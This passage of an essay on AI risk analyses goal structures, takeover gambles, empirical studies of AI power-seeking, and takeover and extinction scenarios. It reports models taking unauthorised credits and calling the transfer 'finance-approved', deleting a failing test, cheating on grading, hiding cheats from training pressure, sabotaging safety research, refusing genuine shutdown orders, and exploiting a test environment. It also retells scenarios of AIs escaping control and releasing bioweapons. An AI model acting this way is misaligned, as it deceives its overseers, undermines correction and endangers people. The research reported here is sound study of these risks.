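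- **Discounted:** the machine adds up the galaxies in use each month, multiplied by 0.999^*t* for month *t*, so each month counts 0.1 per cent less than the one before.

Delay matters even to a machine that doesn't discount the future. *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson, 2015) presents a physicist's model of life spreading between galaxies. In this model, the expansion of the universe keeps carrying matter out of reach, so a civilization that starts later reaches less of it. For simplicity, suppose that a machine will end up with about a billion galaxies and loses one for each month it delays.

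| Goal | One more galaxy, if it has 1 | One more galaxy, if it has a billion | One month saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logarithmic | 0.69 | 0.000000001 | 0.000000001 |
| Capped at 1,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Discounted | 1,000 if usable at once; almost 0 if far away | The same | 0.1 per cent of all future value |

The linear machine, which values each additional galaxy as much as the last, is the paperclip maximiser. The logarithmic machine's goal is also unbounded, since another galaxy always helps, but the gain becomes so small that even a slight concern for the galaxy's inhabitants could outweigh it. The discounting machine, which values later gains less, has almost no reason to seek distant galaxies. The nearest large one is about 2.5 million light years away, and by the time the machine arrived, the discount would have reduced its value to a fraction with some 13,000 zeros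 after the decimal point.

Discounting future rewards might protect other galaxies but make things worse for Earth, because the machine starts there and can take its resources soon. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2026) argues that a patient AI has reason to let people go on producing things it can take later, and that a short-sighted one is much more likely to take everything at once.

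The formulas also determine how much risk a machine will accept. Suppose it can either get 1,000 power stations for certain by cooperating with people, or attempt a takeover that will bring it a billion if it succeeds and leave it with one if it fails. With the same formulas applied to power stations, the linear machine attempts the takeover if its chance of success is better than about one in a million. The logarithmic machine needs a chance better than one in three. The machine with a cap of 1,000 refuses any gamble, because cooperating gives it all it can use. *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* (Shulman, 2010) argues that AI systems that are indifferent to humans but not confident of winning are less likely to succeed than a very powerful AI and also have less motive to fight.

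### Can a capped goal still drive expansion?

A cap on a machine's energy use does not protect life on Earth if the cap is too high. A machine limited to the energy of one star would leave every other galaxy alone but still destroy that life.

Even a low cap may fail, because a machine can never be quite sure that it has reached the cap. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) summarises Bostrom's version of this argument. A machine with the goal of making at least a million paperclips may have miscounted them, and making more raises the probability that it has succeeded. If the goal is exactly a million, extra paperclips would be a mistake, so the machine instead builds more and more computers to check its count.

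Suppose the machine's score is the probability that it has met its goal, and the chance that it has miscounted is one in a million. A check that makes an error ten times less likely raises the score by 0.0000009. The next such check raises it by 0.00000009, and each later gain is a tenth of the one before. The gains never reach zero, so a machine that has no other goal will use up a planet's resources to get the next one.

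A capped goal leads to endless expansion only when expanding sacrifices nothing that the machine values and is almost perfectly safe. If the machine's builders subtracted 0.00000001 from its score for each check, it would make two checks and stop. Seizing a planet could also provoke a fight that put the existing paperclips at risk, and a machine that is already 99.9999 per cent sure of success has very little to gain by taking that risk. A superintelligence with no rivals might meet both conditions, but a weaker system would not.

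### Would developers end up with unbounded goals anyway?

A machine can have an unbounded goal without anyone intending it. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky gives several reasons to expect such goals by default.

OpenAI's model o1 showed tenacity in a security test that required it to break into some software and retrieve a hidden text. A fault in the test had kept the software from starting. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured part of the testing system and used it to start a new copy of the software with an instruction to display the text. Yudkowsky attributes this persistence to the model's training, which rewarded chains of reasoning that solved difficult problems and so taught it to notice errors, back up and try again. He compares it to the chess program Stockfish, which contests every pawn without any passion for chess.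 A less tenacious version that was just as good at winning would be harder to build.

He is probably right that training for hard problems produces systems that don't give up easily. But tenacity is how hard a system pursues its goal, and a goal is unbounded only if the system can never finish it. The o1 model's task was complete once it got what it was looking for, and Stockfish's goal ends with the game. A tenacious machine with a modest goal could do a lot of damage while pursuing it, but would have little reason to continue after achieving it.

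Yudkowsky also argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would count that as a failure and build another one. This is a good reason not to expect all superintelligences to be lazy. However, customers pay for machines that work hard on their tasks and stop when told to, so commercial pressure favours tenacity more clearly than unlimited ambition. The difference between the two shrinks as tasks become more open-ended, because a machine told to make a company as profitable as possible never reaches a point where the job is done, as it would when curing a patient.

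Satisficers are agents that accept any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Yudkowsky points out that building a maximiser may be a good enough plan. It might even be the easiest plan for a lazy machine, just as a lazy person might make hard-working servants if they could.

This shows that a satisficer could cause disaster, but not that it is likely to, because it also accepts countless harmless plans. If the task is to fetch coffee, a machine that takes the first adequate plan it finds will probably find the plan of walking to the kitchen before that of designing a superintelligence. Harder tasks are more dangerous because fewer ordinary plans are good enough. Omohundro had a different reason to expect machines to become maximisers. A theorem of decision theory shows that agents whose choices don't fit the pattern of maximising expected utility can be exploited and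 will predictably lose assets. *AI prediction case study 5* replies that the theorem doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to become a maximiser, partly because the full calculations need more computing power than any real machine has. Even a perfect maximiser need not have an unbounded goal, since the score it maximises can be capped.

Yudkowsky's last argument is that training might give a machine a jumble of a hundred different goals, of which probably at least one would be unbounded, and that one is enough to make the machine seek all the sun's energy. If each goal independently had a 1 per cent chance of being unbounded, the chance that at least one was would be 63 per cent. At 5 per cent each it would be over 99 per cent, and at 0.1 per cent about 10 per cent. But the goals would not be independent, because they would all come from the same training, and nobody knows the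 right percentage.

One unbounded goal can dominate the rest only if its value keeps growing fast enough as the machine expands. Suppose that 99 capped goals, each worth one point, are already satisfied, and that the hundredth is unbounded but has a weight of only 0.001. If its value grows linearly with the number of galaxies, a billion galaxies are worth a million points, which easily outweighs the other 99. If its value grows logarithmically, a billion galaxies are worth about 0.02 points, and the machine won't expand if doing so carries even a 0.03 per cent risk of losing everything else it values. Yudkowsky's reasoning also suggests that a machine with a hundred miscellaneous goals might well have one that favours living things.

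### If only a few machines expand

Even if most AI systems were content with little, a single exception could end up with almost all resources. If 1,000 machines each started with one unit of resources, and one doubled its holdings every year while the rest stayed the same, that machine would hold just over half of the total after ten years and 99.9 per cent after twenty. The goals of a typical machine would then be a poor guide to how most resources were used.

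Olson relies on this kind of selection. He accepts that most advanced civilisations might choose to stay at home, but says that those which expand aggressively "will end up controlling essentially all of the resources of the universe". A single probe that can copy itself is enough to start the expansion. One origin he considers is an accident in which a self-improving AI has a crude goal that gives it no reason to stop at its home world.

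His expanders are so far from their neighbours that nobody interferes until they are already large. A machine on Earth would lack this advantage. The 999 contented machines and their owners would notice a rival that kept doubling, and even a machine with modest goals has a reason to stop a neighbour that will eventually take its share. The selection argument works only if the expander grows too large to stop before the others act.

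Selection also favours expansion, whatever the reason for it. A machine that wanted to fill the galaxy with flourishing creatures would have the same advantage as a paperclip maximiser. The forum post *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* argues that goals which lead a machine to become more intelligent and keep its options open have a "systematic Darwinian advantage". According to the post, any final winner will care about intelligence for its own sake, not about paperclips or human morality. Such a machine would be as dangerous as a paperclip maximiser to anyone in its way.

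### Could a maximiser restrain itself?

Gans accepts the linear goal and the indifference, but argues that a paperclip maximiser might still leave people alone. He starts with an economy in which the strong take whatever they like from the weak. If an AI is stronger than everyone else and can always use more resources, it takes everything. But the AI doesn't have that power when people first switch it on, and Gans asks how it would become so strong.

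He assumes that the AI can improve itself only by creating other AIs that specialise in particular tasks, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. That specialist would be stronger than its creator and would have a different goal. It would put every resource into becoming more powerful and leave nothing for paperclips. The paperclip maximiser foresees this and never switches the specialist on, because a modest number of paperclips is better than none. It may still create research assistants, since they can't take anything from it. Without the power to steal, it has to get its resources by trading with people, who are then no worse off for its existence.

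To avoid this problem, the creator could give the specialist the goal of handing over whatever it gains, but Gans thinks this could fail for the same reason that a capped goal can. The specialist would never be certain that its work was done, so it would keep gathering power, using resources that its creator wanted for paperclips. He is more worried about the assumption that improvement requires a separate agent. If a machine can make itself more powerful and keep its original goal, the restraint disappears. Gans says his paper can't determine whether this is possible.

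Another weakness in Gans's argument is that software can make exact copies of itself, as Bostrom notes, and a copy of a paperclip maximiser would have the same goal. Copies that learned to seize resources would have little reason to cheat one another, as long as they valued paperclips no matter who made them. Thompson sets Gans's argument aside by assuming that a superintelligence could control its assistants. That may be true of a mature superintelligence, but the argument is stronger for an earlier machine that can build a more powerful successor and doesn't yet know how to make that successor share its goals. Such a machine faces the same problem as its human developers, and may be more cautious than they are.

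## Do AI systems trained so far show such goals?

We can't predict from theory which goals training will produce, but experiments on existing systems give some indication. Most of these systems are large language models, which learn to predict text and are then trained to answer questions and do tasks. Many now work as agents, running commands and using software over many steps with little supervision.

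### How training can produce a goal nobody chose

Developers train a language model by scoring its behaviour, not by writing a goal into it. A training program adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may reward something the developers don't want. If a model earns points when its code passes a set of tests, for example, it can also earn them by tampering with the tests. Even when the score is well chosen, different goals earn the same score if they lead to the same behaviour during training. The program that learned to collect keys instead of opening chests had trained in mazes with many chests and few keys, where picking up every key was the best way to open chests, so its mistake showed only when keys were plentiful.

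*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) criticises the common belief that a model trained to maximise a reward will try to maximise that reward. Training never fits a model perfectly to its objective, partly because the data are limited. A reward with no upper limit therefore need not produce an agent with an unbounded goal, which weakens the paperclip story in one respect. For the same reason, a harmless reward does not guarantee a harmless goal.

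A desire for resources could arise from ordinary rewards. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that reward functions often mix what people ultimately want with their beliefs about how to get it. Suppose trainers reward a business agent for building up cash, because cash helps a company survive. The agent might learn to value cash for its own sake and keep hoarding it even when the company has more than it can use.

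In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) warned that future systems trained like today's could learn to act deceptively. Some of this was speculation at the time, but researchers have since seen models learn to exploit flawed scoring. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four training games, each with a loophole, such as a reward the model could tamper with or a chance to grade its own work. Models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to.

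### Do models take more than their task requires?

An agent with an unbounded goal would overshoot a target it could simply meet. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested for this in two small language models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one task, the model had to keep a quantity close to a target while random changes pushed it up and down. At each step, the model chose how much to add, and if the level was too high, it only had to wait. Both models mostly did this well.

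The models did much worse with two independent quantities, each with a target of 100. In one run, GPT-4o-mini let one quantity climb to about 300 above its target within 30 steps. It then added 15 units, then 20, 25, 30 and so on at successive steps, with a few interruptions. By step 100 the quantity was 10,978 units too high. In another task, the models collected two goods. Each extra unit of a good was worth less than the last, so the best plan was to collect both evenly. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put all its effort into one good from the eleventh step onwards and finished with 1,076 units of it and 154 of the other. A hint about balance helped, but the failures still occurred.

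Pihlakas and Kuriakose think these failures resemble those of a runaway maximiser, but the first run may have a simpler explanation. A system that sought as much as possible could have taken 325 units at step 31, as the model did at step 99. Instead the model continued an arithmetic sequence, as a text predictor might after reading a list of its own recent actions. Pihlakas and Kuriakose list this kind of self-imitation as one possible explanation, and a habit of maximising picked up in training as another. They selected runs to illustrate the failures and give no overall failure rates, and both models are much weaker than current ones. The results do show that a model can respect a limit for dozens of steps and then ignore it, which would be dangerous, whatever the cause, if the model controlled a real power grid.

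### Do models seek power?

Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence found many systems that exploited flaws in their scoring, but no public example of a misaligned AI seeking power. Researchers have since built tests for such behaviour. One, InstrumentalEval, uses 76 tasks to check whether a model's answers include reasoning about evading shutdown, copying itself, hacking or deceiving people.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used it to test OLMo-3-7B-Think at several stages of training, with another AI judging the answers. After the model had learned to imitate example answers, 25.0 per cent of its responses contained such reasoning. The share rose to 38.2 per cent after training to prefer the better of two answers, and to 46.1 per cent after 200 steps of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. By the end of training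 it had fallen to 11.8 per cent. In a larger version of the model, the share fell from 35.5 per cent after the imitation stage to 22.4 per cent at the end of training.

This counts against the idea that reinforcement learning steadily makes models more inclined to seek power. However, a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 69 per cent of the answers on average, and on 55 per cent at the peak. The test measures what a model writes, which may differ from what it would do. The training also rewarded correct answers to self-contained problems, so acquiring anything would have done little to increase the model's reward. Training an agent to run a company for a year might have a different effect.

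*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested models' actions by putting seven models in charge of a Linux computer, isolated from real systems, and giving them ordinary maintenance jobs. Power-seeking meant taking resources, permissions or other control beyond what the job required. For instance, a model might create a user account as instructed but also give itself unrestricted access. An AI judge flagged 51 of the 2,800 completed tasks, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of those, or 1.4 per cent of the total. The judge flagged every run in which the researchers explicitly told a model to expand its privileges and keep going when told to stop, so the low rate was not due to the judge missing obvious cases.

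The corrected rates ranged from zero for Grok 4 Fast to 5.6 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Much of Gemini's behaviour seemed to reflect confusion more than ambition. It could see the names of later jobs, and after finishing one it sometimes guessed what the next involved and started without instructions. Threatening the models with termination if they failed too many tests did not increase power-seeking overall. Claude Opus 4.6 responded by going back to repair earlier failures in its assigned work, and openly said it was doing so to stay in operation.

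### Why do models take shortcuts?

Knowing that misbehaviour is rare doesn't explain why it happens. Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, investigated the causes by changing one feature of a situation at a time. They gave ten models seven office-style computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, a team's cloud service was about to slow down because its budget had run short. The model could cut usage and ask for an extension, or take credits from another team without the finance department's approval.

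The models took shortcuts in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of these cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took no shortcuts. The table gives rates calculated from the published comparisons, with 210 runs in each situation.

| Situation | Runs in which models took the shortcut |
|---|---|
| Rules forbid the shortcut; the official route works | 1.9% |
| The same, but the instructions call the task critical | 1.9% |
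| Rules forbid the shortcut; the official route does not work | 17.6% |
| Rules allow the shortcut, and it is useful | 8.1% |
| Rules allow the shortcut, but it is useless | 0.5% |

The last two rows are the most informative about instrumental convergence. If the models had valued extra credits or access for their own sake, they should have taken them even when doing so didn't help with the task, but they almost never did. This supports the view that models sometimes acquire resources because they are useful, and is evidence against a general tendency to seek resources. In most of the cases with clear records, the agent had tried the official route first.

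Models also responded differently to the same obstacle. When the budget was still 500 credits short, GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Some agents gave false accounts of their actions, and one of them described an unauthorised transfer as "finance-approved". Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no direct evidence of coherent planning against users' interests.

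Taking 500 credits to finish a job is overreach within a task. The expansion scenario requires a goal that would lead the agent to keep acquiring credits after the service was running again, and to pursue the same aim in its next job. None of the shortcuts in this experiment required such a goal. But over a project lasting years, even an agent that habitually took only what the task needed could acquire a lot of resources.

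Tests of resistance to shutdown are similarly hard to interpret. Some researchers have reported that models often interfered with attempts to stop them, but follow-up work attributed much of this to ambiguous instructions. Azarm and colleagues also found that some models refused genuine orders to abandon a task, often because they mistook the orders for trickery. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 60 to 70 per cent of cases. A refusal based on a mistake is not evidence of a survival drive, but it would still be a problem for anyone who urgently needed to stop the model.

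### Does cheating become a lasting habit?

The clearest misbehaviour in current models is reward hacking, or earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study how it spreads. Each agent had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it and passing it required a cheat that the instructions forbade. An honest agent could report the fault or submit code that failed the test.

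In the first experiment, 7 per cent of agents working alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of members' work, 94 per cent of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Some agents justified copying the cheat by saying the record showed it was acceptable. But apparent approval can't be the whole explanation, because 34 per cent still cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected nearly all the cheats they saw. The record also showed agents how to cheat, which they might not have worked out alone.

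Vaid then tested whether the behaviour would last. When agents moved on to a new problem in the same conversation, with no teammates' work in view, 70 per cent of those who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those who had seen an empty record. When a fresh copy of the model took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent. Most of the effect therefore depended on staying in the same conversation. The experiments did not train the models, so a new copy started without the habit. If a company trained its next model on work that included accepted cheats, the habit could become part of the model itself.

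Honest agents could also limit the spread of cheating. In one experiment, a single cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning from an honest teammate reduced that to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Agents that copy cheating but heed a warning look very different from agents determined to maximise their score.

Companies have looked for more serious misbehaviour. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that Google's model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it, but in rare cases tried to game its grading during training. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

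The absence of suspicious reasoning is only weakly reassuring, because training can teach a model not to mention what it is doing. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes an example from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small experimental run, training put pressure on the model's written reasoning as well as on its answers. Words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent, while signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of cheats that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Tests that check what an agent did to a computer, such as *Instrumental Choices*, avoid this problem.

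Other results are less comforting than Google's. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes models that covertly sabotaged AI research when they objected to the experiment. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro undermined a training pipeline. According to SnipVote's *GPT-6 Astra sabotages AI safety efforts* (2026), a pair of AI-written summaries of an OpenAI report, GPT-6 Astra completed 40 per cent fewer tasks when they were presented as safety research rather than capabilities work. It invented obstacles and abandoned solutions that worked.

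This kind of sabotage is evidence that training can produce aims that developers did not intend and that models may hide. But it doesn't suggest indifference or a drive to acquire resources. A model that undermines an experiment because it objects to the work is acting as if it cares about something besides its score. That could be reassuring if its objections were sound, but people still couldn't rely on the model to do what they ask.

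### Restraint and concern for living things

Some models follow rules even when they could gain by breaking them. Vaid examined 84 cases in which Claude Opus 5.5 could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, and the model reported the faulty test in all of them. In *Instrumental Choices*, agents completed 98.9 per cent of tasks when an honest method was available, and they usually used that method. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* lists a "lack of consistent dangerous goals" among its main claims and cites an audit and monitoring as support.

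Giving up easily can also make a model look well behaved. Grok 4 Fast, the model with no confirmed power-seeking in *SysAdmin*, typically gave up on a hard task after four or five turns. It completed at most 43 per cent of its tasks, while GPT-5.2 completed 75 per cent but cheated more, once by deleting a test script it couldn't pass. Across all models, power-seeking occurred in 8.7 per cent of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0 per cent of those that took five or fewer. This lends some support to Yudkowsky's worry about tenacity. But Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest completion rates, about 75 to 81 per cent, and a power-seeking rate of only 1.0 per cent, so a model can be competent without often seeking power.

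There is little evidence on whether AI systems value life, as distinct from obeying rules. *Bioalignment* (2026) used 50 prompts that asked for probabilities to measure whether models favour biological systems as solutions to future problems. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, but it had helped to write the prompts. Further training on a few million tokens (fragments of text) was enough to shift the preferences of small models. The paper speculates that a preference for biology might make an autonomous AI more inclined to preserve living systems, but acknowledges that nobody knows how the stated probabilities relate to what a model would do.

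A machine that preserves life because life is useful to it may stop when it finds a better tool. *Beyond the greenwash* (2026) argues that teaching models that biology is useful for AI might reduce some extreme risks but would probably not make them better stewards of the planet. It favours continuing a model's basic training on real texts, in the hope of instilling a deeper attitude. Later training might still remove that attitude. The paper cites earlier findings that fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, can remove safe behaviour almost by accident.

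If a preference for living things is this easy to change, a superintelligence won't necessarily be indifferent to them, but developers can't assume that training it on human writing will make it care about them.

### Would the results carry over to a superintelligence?

No test has offered a model a realistic chance of taking over the world, which is the most obvious reason for doubt. An agent may leave 500 credits alone because the gain is small, but it might act differently if it could gain a planet. In the example of the inhabited valley, a test run before the agent's technology improved would have shown nothing wrong.

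*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this concern. It considers an agent that maximises a proxy, an imperfect substitute for what people want. Under the paper's assumptions, a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about human wishes. A less capable agent can do useful work with a much simpler proxy, so good results from weak systems would be poor evidence that strong ones will also give good results. However, the proof assumes that the agent maximises its proxy, and nobody has shown that current training methods produce such an agent.

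Tests can also miss power-seeking. Tasks in *SysAdmin* lasted at most 25 turns, and Azarm and colleagues suggest that power-seeking might need days or weeks to emerge. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of such awareness in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, but they could not detect awareness that a model did not put in writing. Small samples can miss rare behaviour. Claude Opus 4.6 took no shortcuts in 168 runs, but even if the runs were independent, that would rule out only rates above about 1.8 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. At a rate of 1 per cent, a system that did a million tasks a day would overreach in 10,000 of them.

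Bad results may also fail to carry over to later systems. Several of the failures came from confusion, such as Gemini's guesses about its next job or GPT-4o-mini's endless sequence, and a more capable system should be less prone to those. Developers can also train against a fault once they find it. In the OLMo model, more training first increased power-seeking answers and then reduced them below their starting level, so a test halfway through would have overstated the final model's power-seeking.

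Since Hadshar's review, researchers have found small amounts of power-seeking in controlled tests, mostly in pursuit of an assigned task. They have also seen models deceive and sabotage. They have not shown that any existing model has a lasting goal of acquiring unlimited resources. The second premise holds only if future training produces such a goal or existing models already have one that tests have not detected.

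## Could an AI gain enough power to act on its goals?

An AI with unlimited ambitions can do little harm if people are able to stop it. The third premise is that they are not. Intelligence alone would not put an AI in that position. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list several other conditions, including freedom to act, access to outside systems, the ability to persist, and weak safeguards. For the expansion scenario, one AI or a group of cooperating AIs would have to do four things:

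1. Out-plan human institutions, including companies and governments that use AI themselves.
2. Act in the physical world, through robots, networked machines, or people whom it pays, persuades or threatens.
3. Survive opposition from people and other AI systems once they notice what it is doing.
4. Run mines, power plants and chip factories with no human labour.

An AI that could do only the first three might rule the world, but it could not kill everyone, because it would still depend on people to keep running. Chips wear out and power lines fail, and people do most of the repairs. If everyone died tomorrow, today's AI systems would soon stop running.

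### An AI that still needs people

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk at the evaluation group METR, proposed the term "self-sufficient AI population" to describe the fourth ability. It means a set of AI systems, with their chips, robots and power supply, that could keep copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The population would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, construct buildings to house them and generate electricity. Later it would have to replace materials that ran short and deal with pollution from its own factories.

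An AI's self-sufficiency depends on what people have built as well as on how clever the AI is. An AI that knows how to maintain a power plant still needs people if no robots can do the work. Cotra argues that misaligned AIs would have to become self-sufficient before killing everyone, or they "would be taking themselves down with us". A reckless or mistaken AI might kill everyone sooner, but it could not then keep expanding.

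An AI's dependence on people protects only as many of them as it needs. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee both think the current AI population needs tens of millions of people. If automation cut that to 10,000 technicians, an AI would have a practical reason to keep them and the people who feed them alive, but not the other eight billion people. Cotra therefore wants researchers to map the whole chain of production and track how many people AI needs over time. Once that number falls to thousands or hundreds, she says, a small group of coerced or willing helpers could be enough.

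### Two takeover stories

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells the story of Sable, an AI with preferences nobody intended, built by a fictional company called Galvanic. Sable gets copies of itself out of Galvanic's control and quietly gathers money, computers and human helpers. It then causes a pandemic that leaves society short of workers and dependent on AI and robots. By the end it is a superintelligence that doesn't need people. According to the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares made Galvanic fairly careful so that Sable would face a challenge.

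The story depends on one AI pulling far ahead of all the others. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI as smart as Sable?*, on the same website, Yudkowsky and Soares defend this as their best guess. They expect superintelligence to differ in kind from today's language models, so the first AI to reach it would leave the rest behind, as humans did other animals. But they concede that there may be no such difference and that competing companies may improve their systems at the same pace. They say their argument doesn't depend on this difference, and that a story without it would have been harder to write and full of distracting detail about factions of AIs.

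That detail matters, though, because if several AIs were about as capable as Sable, the story would have to explain why none of them exposed it, or why they all joined it. Yudkowsky and Soares are less apologetic about the story's pace. In *Why did you have Sable’s expansion phase go that way?* they call the story an especially slow and comprehensible version of events, and say it is entirely plausible that Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself and got a superintelligence almost at once.

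The other well-known story is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in 2025. It has two endings, and Lifland retells both in Filan's interview *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). In early 2027, AI systems come close to doing all the coding at the leading American company. China steals the company's model, which leaves the two countries only months apart in AI development. The AI takes over the research and is superintelligent by the end of the year. By then, staff have found signs that it is sabotaging safety work. In the race ending, a committee of officials and company leaders votes to continue despite these signs.

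In the AI 2027 scenario, an AI builds its successor to share its own goals, and the company developing it and the government come to rely on its advice. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, most of the economy is automated by about 2029. The United States and China both set aside special zones where robots build factories that make more robots. In 2030, once the AI is sure that this industry can run without people, it kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. According to Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, the AI does this to make room for solar panels and data centres.

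The AI in this story doesn't need to escape from its company the way Sable does. Lifland explains that the leading companies own most advanced chips, so an escaped AI would have too few to keep up with AIs still inside those companies, and people might notice its copies. By staying, it gains influence over the company and then over the government. It also has little reason to hurry. Waiting would put a few distant galaxies out of its reach, but Lifland thinks they are too small a share of the total to matter much.

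The *AI 2027* scenario depends on only about a year passing between automated coding and superintelligence, which is too little time for people to discover the AI's goals. The AI also has to give its successor the goals it intends, which its developers failed to do when they built it. Lifland thinks it could, mainly because it would put at least a thousand times as much thought into the problem as human researchers could.

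The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario, has changed its forecasts more than once. At publication, Kokotajlo thought there was an even chance of AI matching top experts at nearly everything by 2028. The Irish Examiner reported that the group later pushed autonomous coding back to the early 2030s and superintelligence to 2034. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved its dates earlier again, with Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" going from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it.

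The AI Futures Project (2026) later found that the world was moving at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the scenario's pace. It also judged very fast jumps to superintelligence less likely than before, because the earlier model had left out the time it takes to train a new system before better methods improve results.

Lifland's estimate of whether a misaligned AI would kill all humans affects the extinction scenario more than any of these dates. He puts the chance at less than 50 per cent, since keeping them alive would demand so little of it. Many of his co-authors put it close to 50 per cent when they wrote the story. So not everyone in the group was confident that an AI takeover would end with everyone dead.

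### How hard would it be to kill everyone?

Both stories feature a deliberate pandemic. RAND, an American research organisation that has long studied nuclear war, examined whether means like this could drive humans extinct. Lead author Michael Vermeer describes the 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

Vermeer worked with an engineer and a mathematician. They started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. Then they tried to prove themselves wrong. They did not ask whether an AI would want to kill everyone, only whether it could, and they did not count a collapse of civilisation as success. They examined three routes:

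- Nuclear war would probably leave survivors, even if an AI launched all of the more than 12,000 warheads in the world. There are too few to hit everyone or to contaminate all farmland, and the fires would put less ash into the air than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.
- Engineered disease was a plausible threat. But a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI would also have to reach communities that had cut themselves off.
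- Ordinary global warming would leave habitable places, perhaps near the poles. Gases much more potent than carbon dioxide could remove even those, if an AI got industry to produce enough of them without international monitors stepping in.

Vermeer's team concluded that extinction was possible but "immensely challenging", and that none of the three routes could lead to it by accident. An AI would need the objective of causing extinction, control over the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while it hid its actions, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. But the team thought someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

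The study is good evidence that a single disaster, however terrible, would probably leave survivors. Its finding about accidents doesn't apply to the expansion scenario, because the team looked only at ways of killing people on purpose. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* treats deaths during a takeover and deaths from the industrial growth that follows as separate possibilities. In the second case, the AI's industry kills people without anyone having to plan it, by destroying the conditions they need to live. For example, it might overheat the planet or capture its sunlight.

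AISafety.info's *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* responds to forecasters who point to people in remote and harsh places as likely survivors. These people might survive a plague by isolating themselves, and the AI might not bother to hunt them down, but they could not escape an industry that kept growing until it covered the land. An AI in full control would also have plenty of time, whereas a plague has to kill people before they can respond.

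This reply removes the first of the four requirements, since the AI no longer needs extinction as an objective. The other three remain, and the last becomes harder to meet. An AI that only wanted to outlive humanity could do so with a small industrial base, but one that kills through expansion needs an industry big enough to change the whole planet. AISafety.info's argument begins with a superintelligence that already has "uncontested control of the world", so it assumes the third premise without establishing it.

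### What AI can do in late 2026

Software agents have improved fastest at long tasks. METR rates tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, then finds the length at which an AI succeeds half the time. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, gives this length as about 30 seconds in 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by spring 2026. That is a doubling roughly every four and a half months. By late 2026 the best systems often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more.

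METR measures the length of tasks an AI can complete half the time, but a 50% success rate is a low standard for a conspiracy. A plan with ten successive steps, each with an even chance of success and no retries, would work about once in a thousand attempts. An AI could retry many of the steps, but not the ones where failure would alert people. Reliability against opponents may therefore matter more than the length of task an AI can manage, and METR's measure provides little information about that reliability.

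AI also writes most of the code at the leading companies, including code for building the next models. Estimates of how much this speeds up programmers vary widely. The AI Futures Project cites a METR study that found a speedup factor between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought was too low, and an April 2026 survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated about 4. Kokotajlo estimates 2. He expects the factor to reach about 20 by the time an automated coder arrives, and assumes that the factor minus one doubles every five months.

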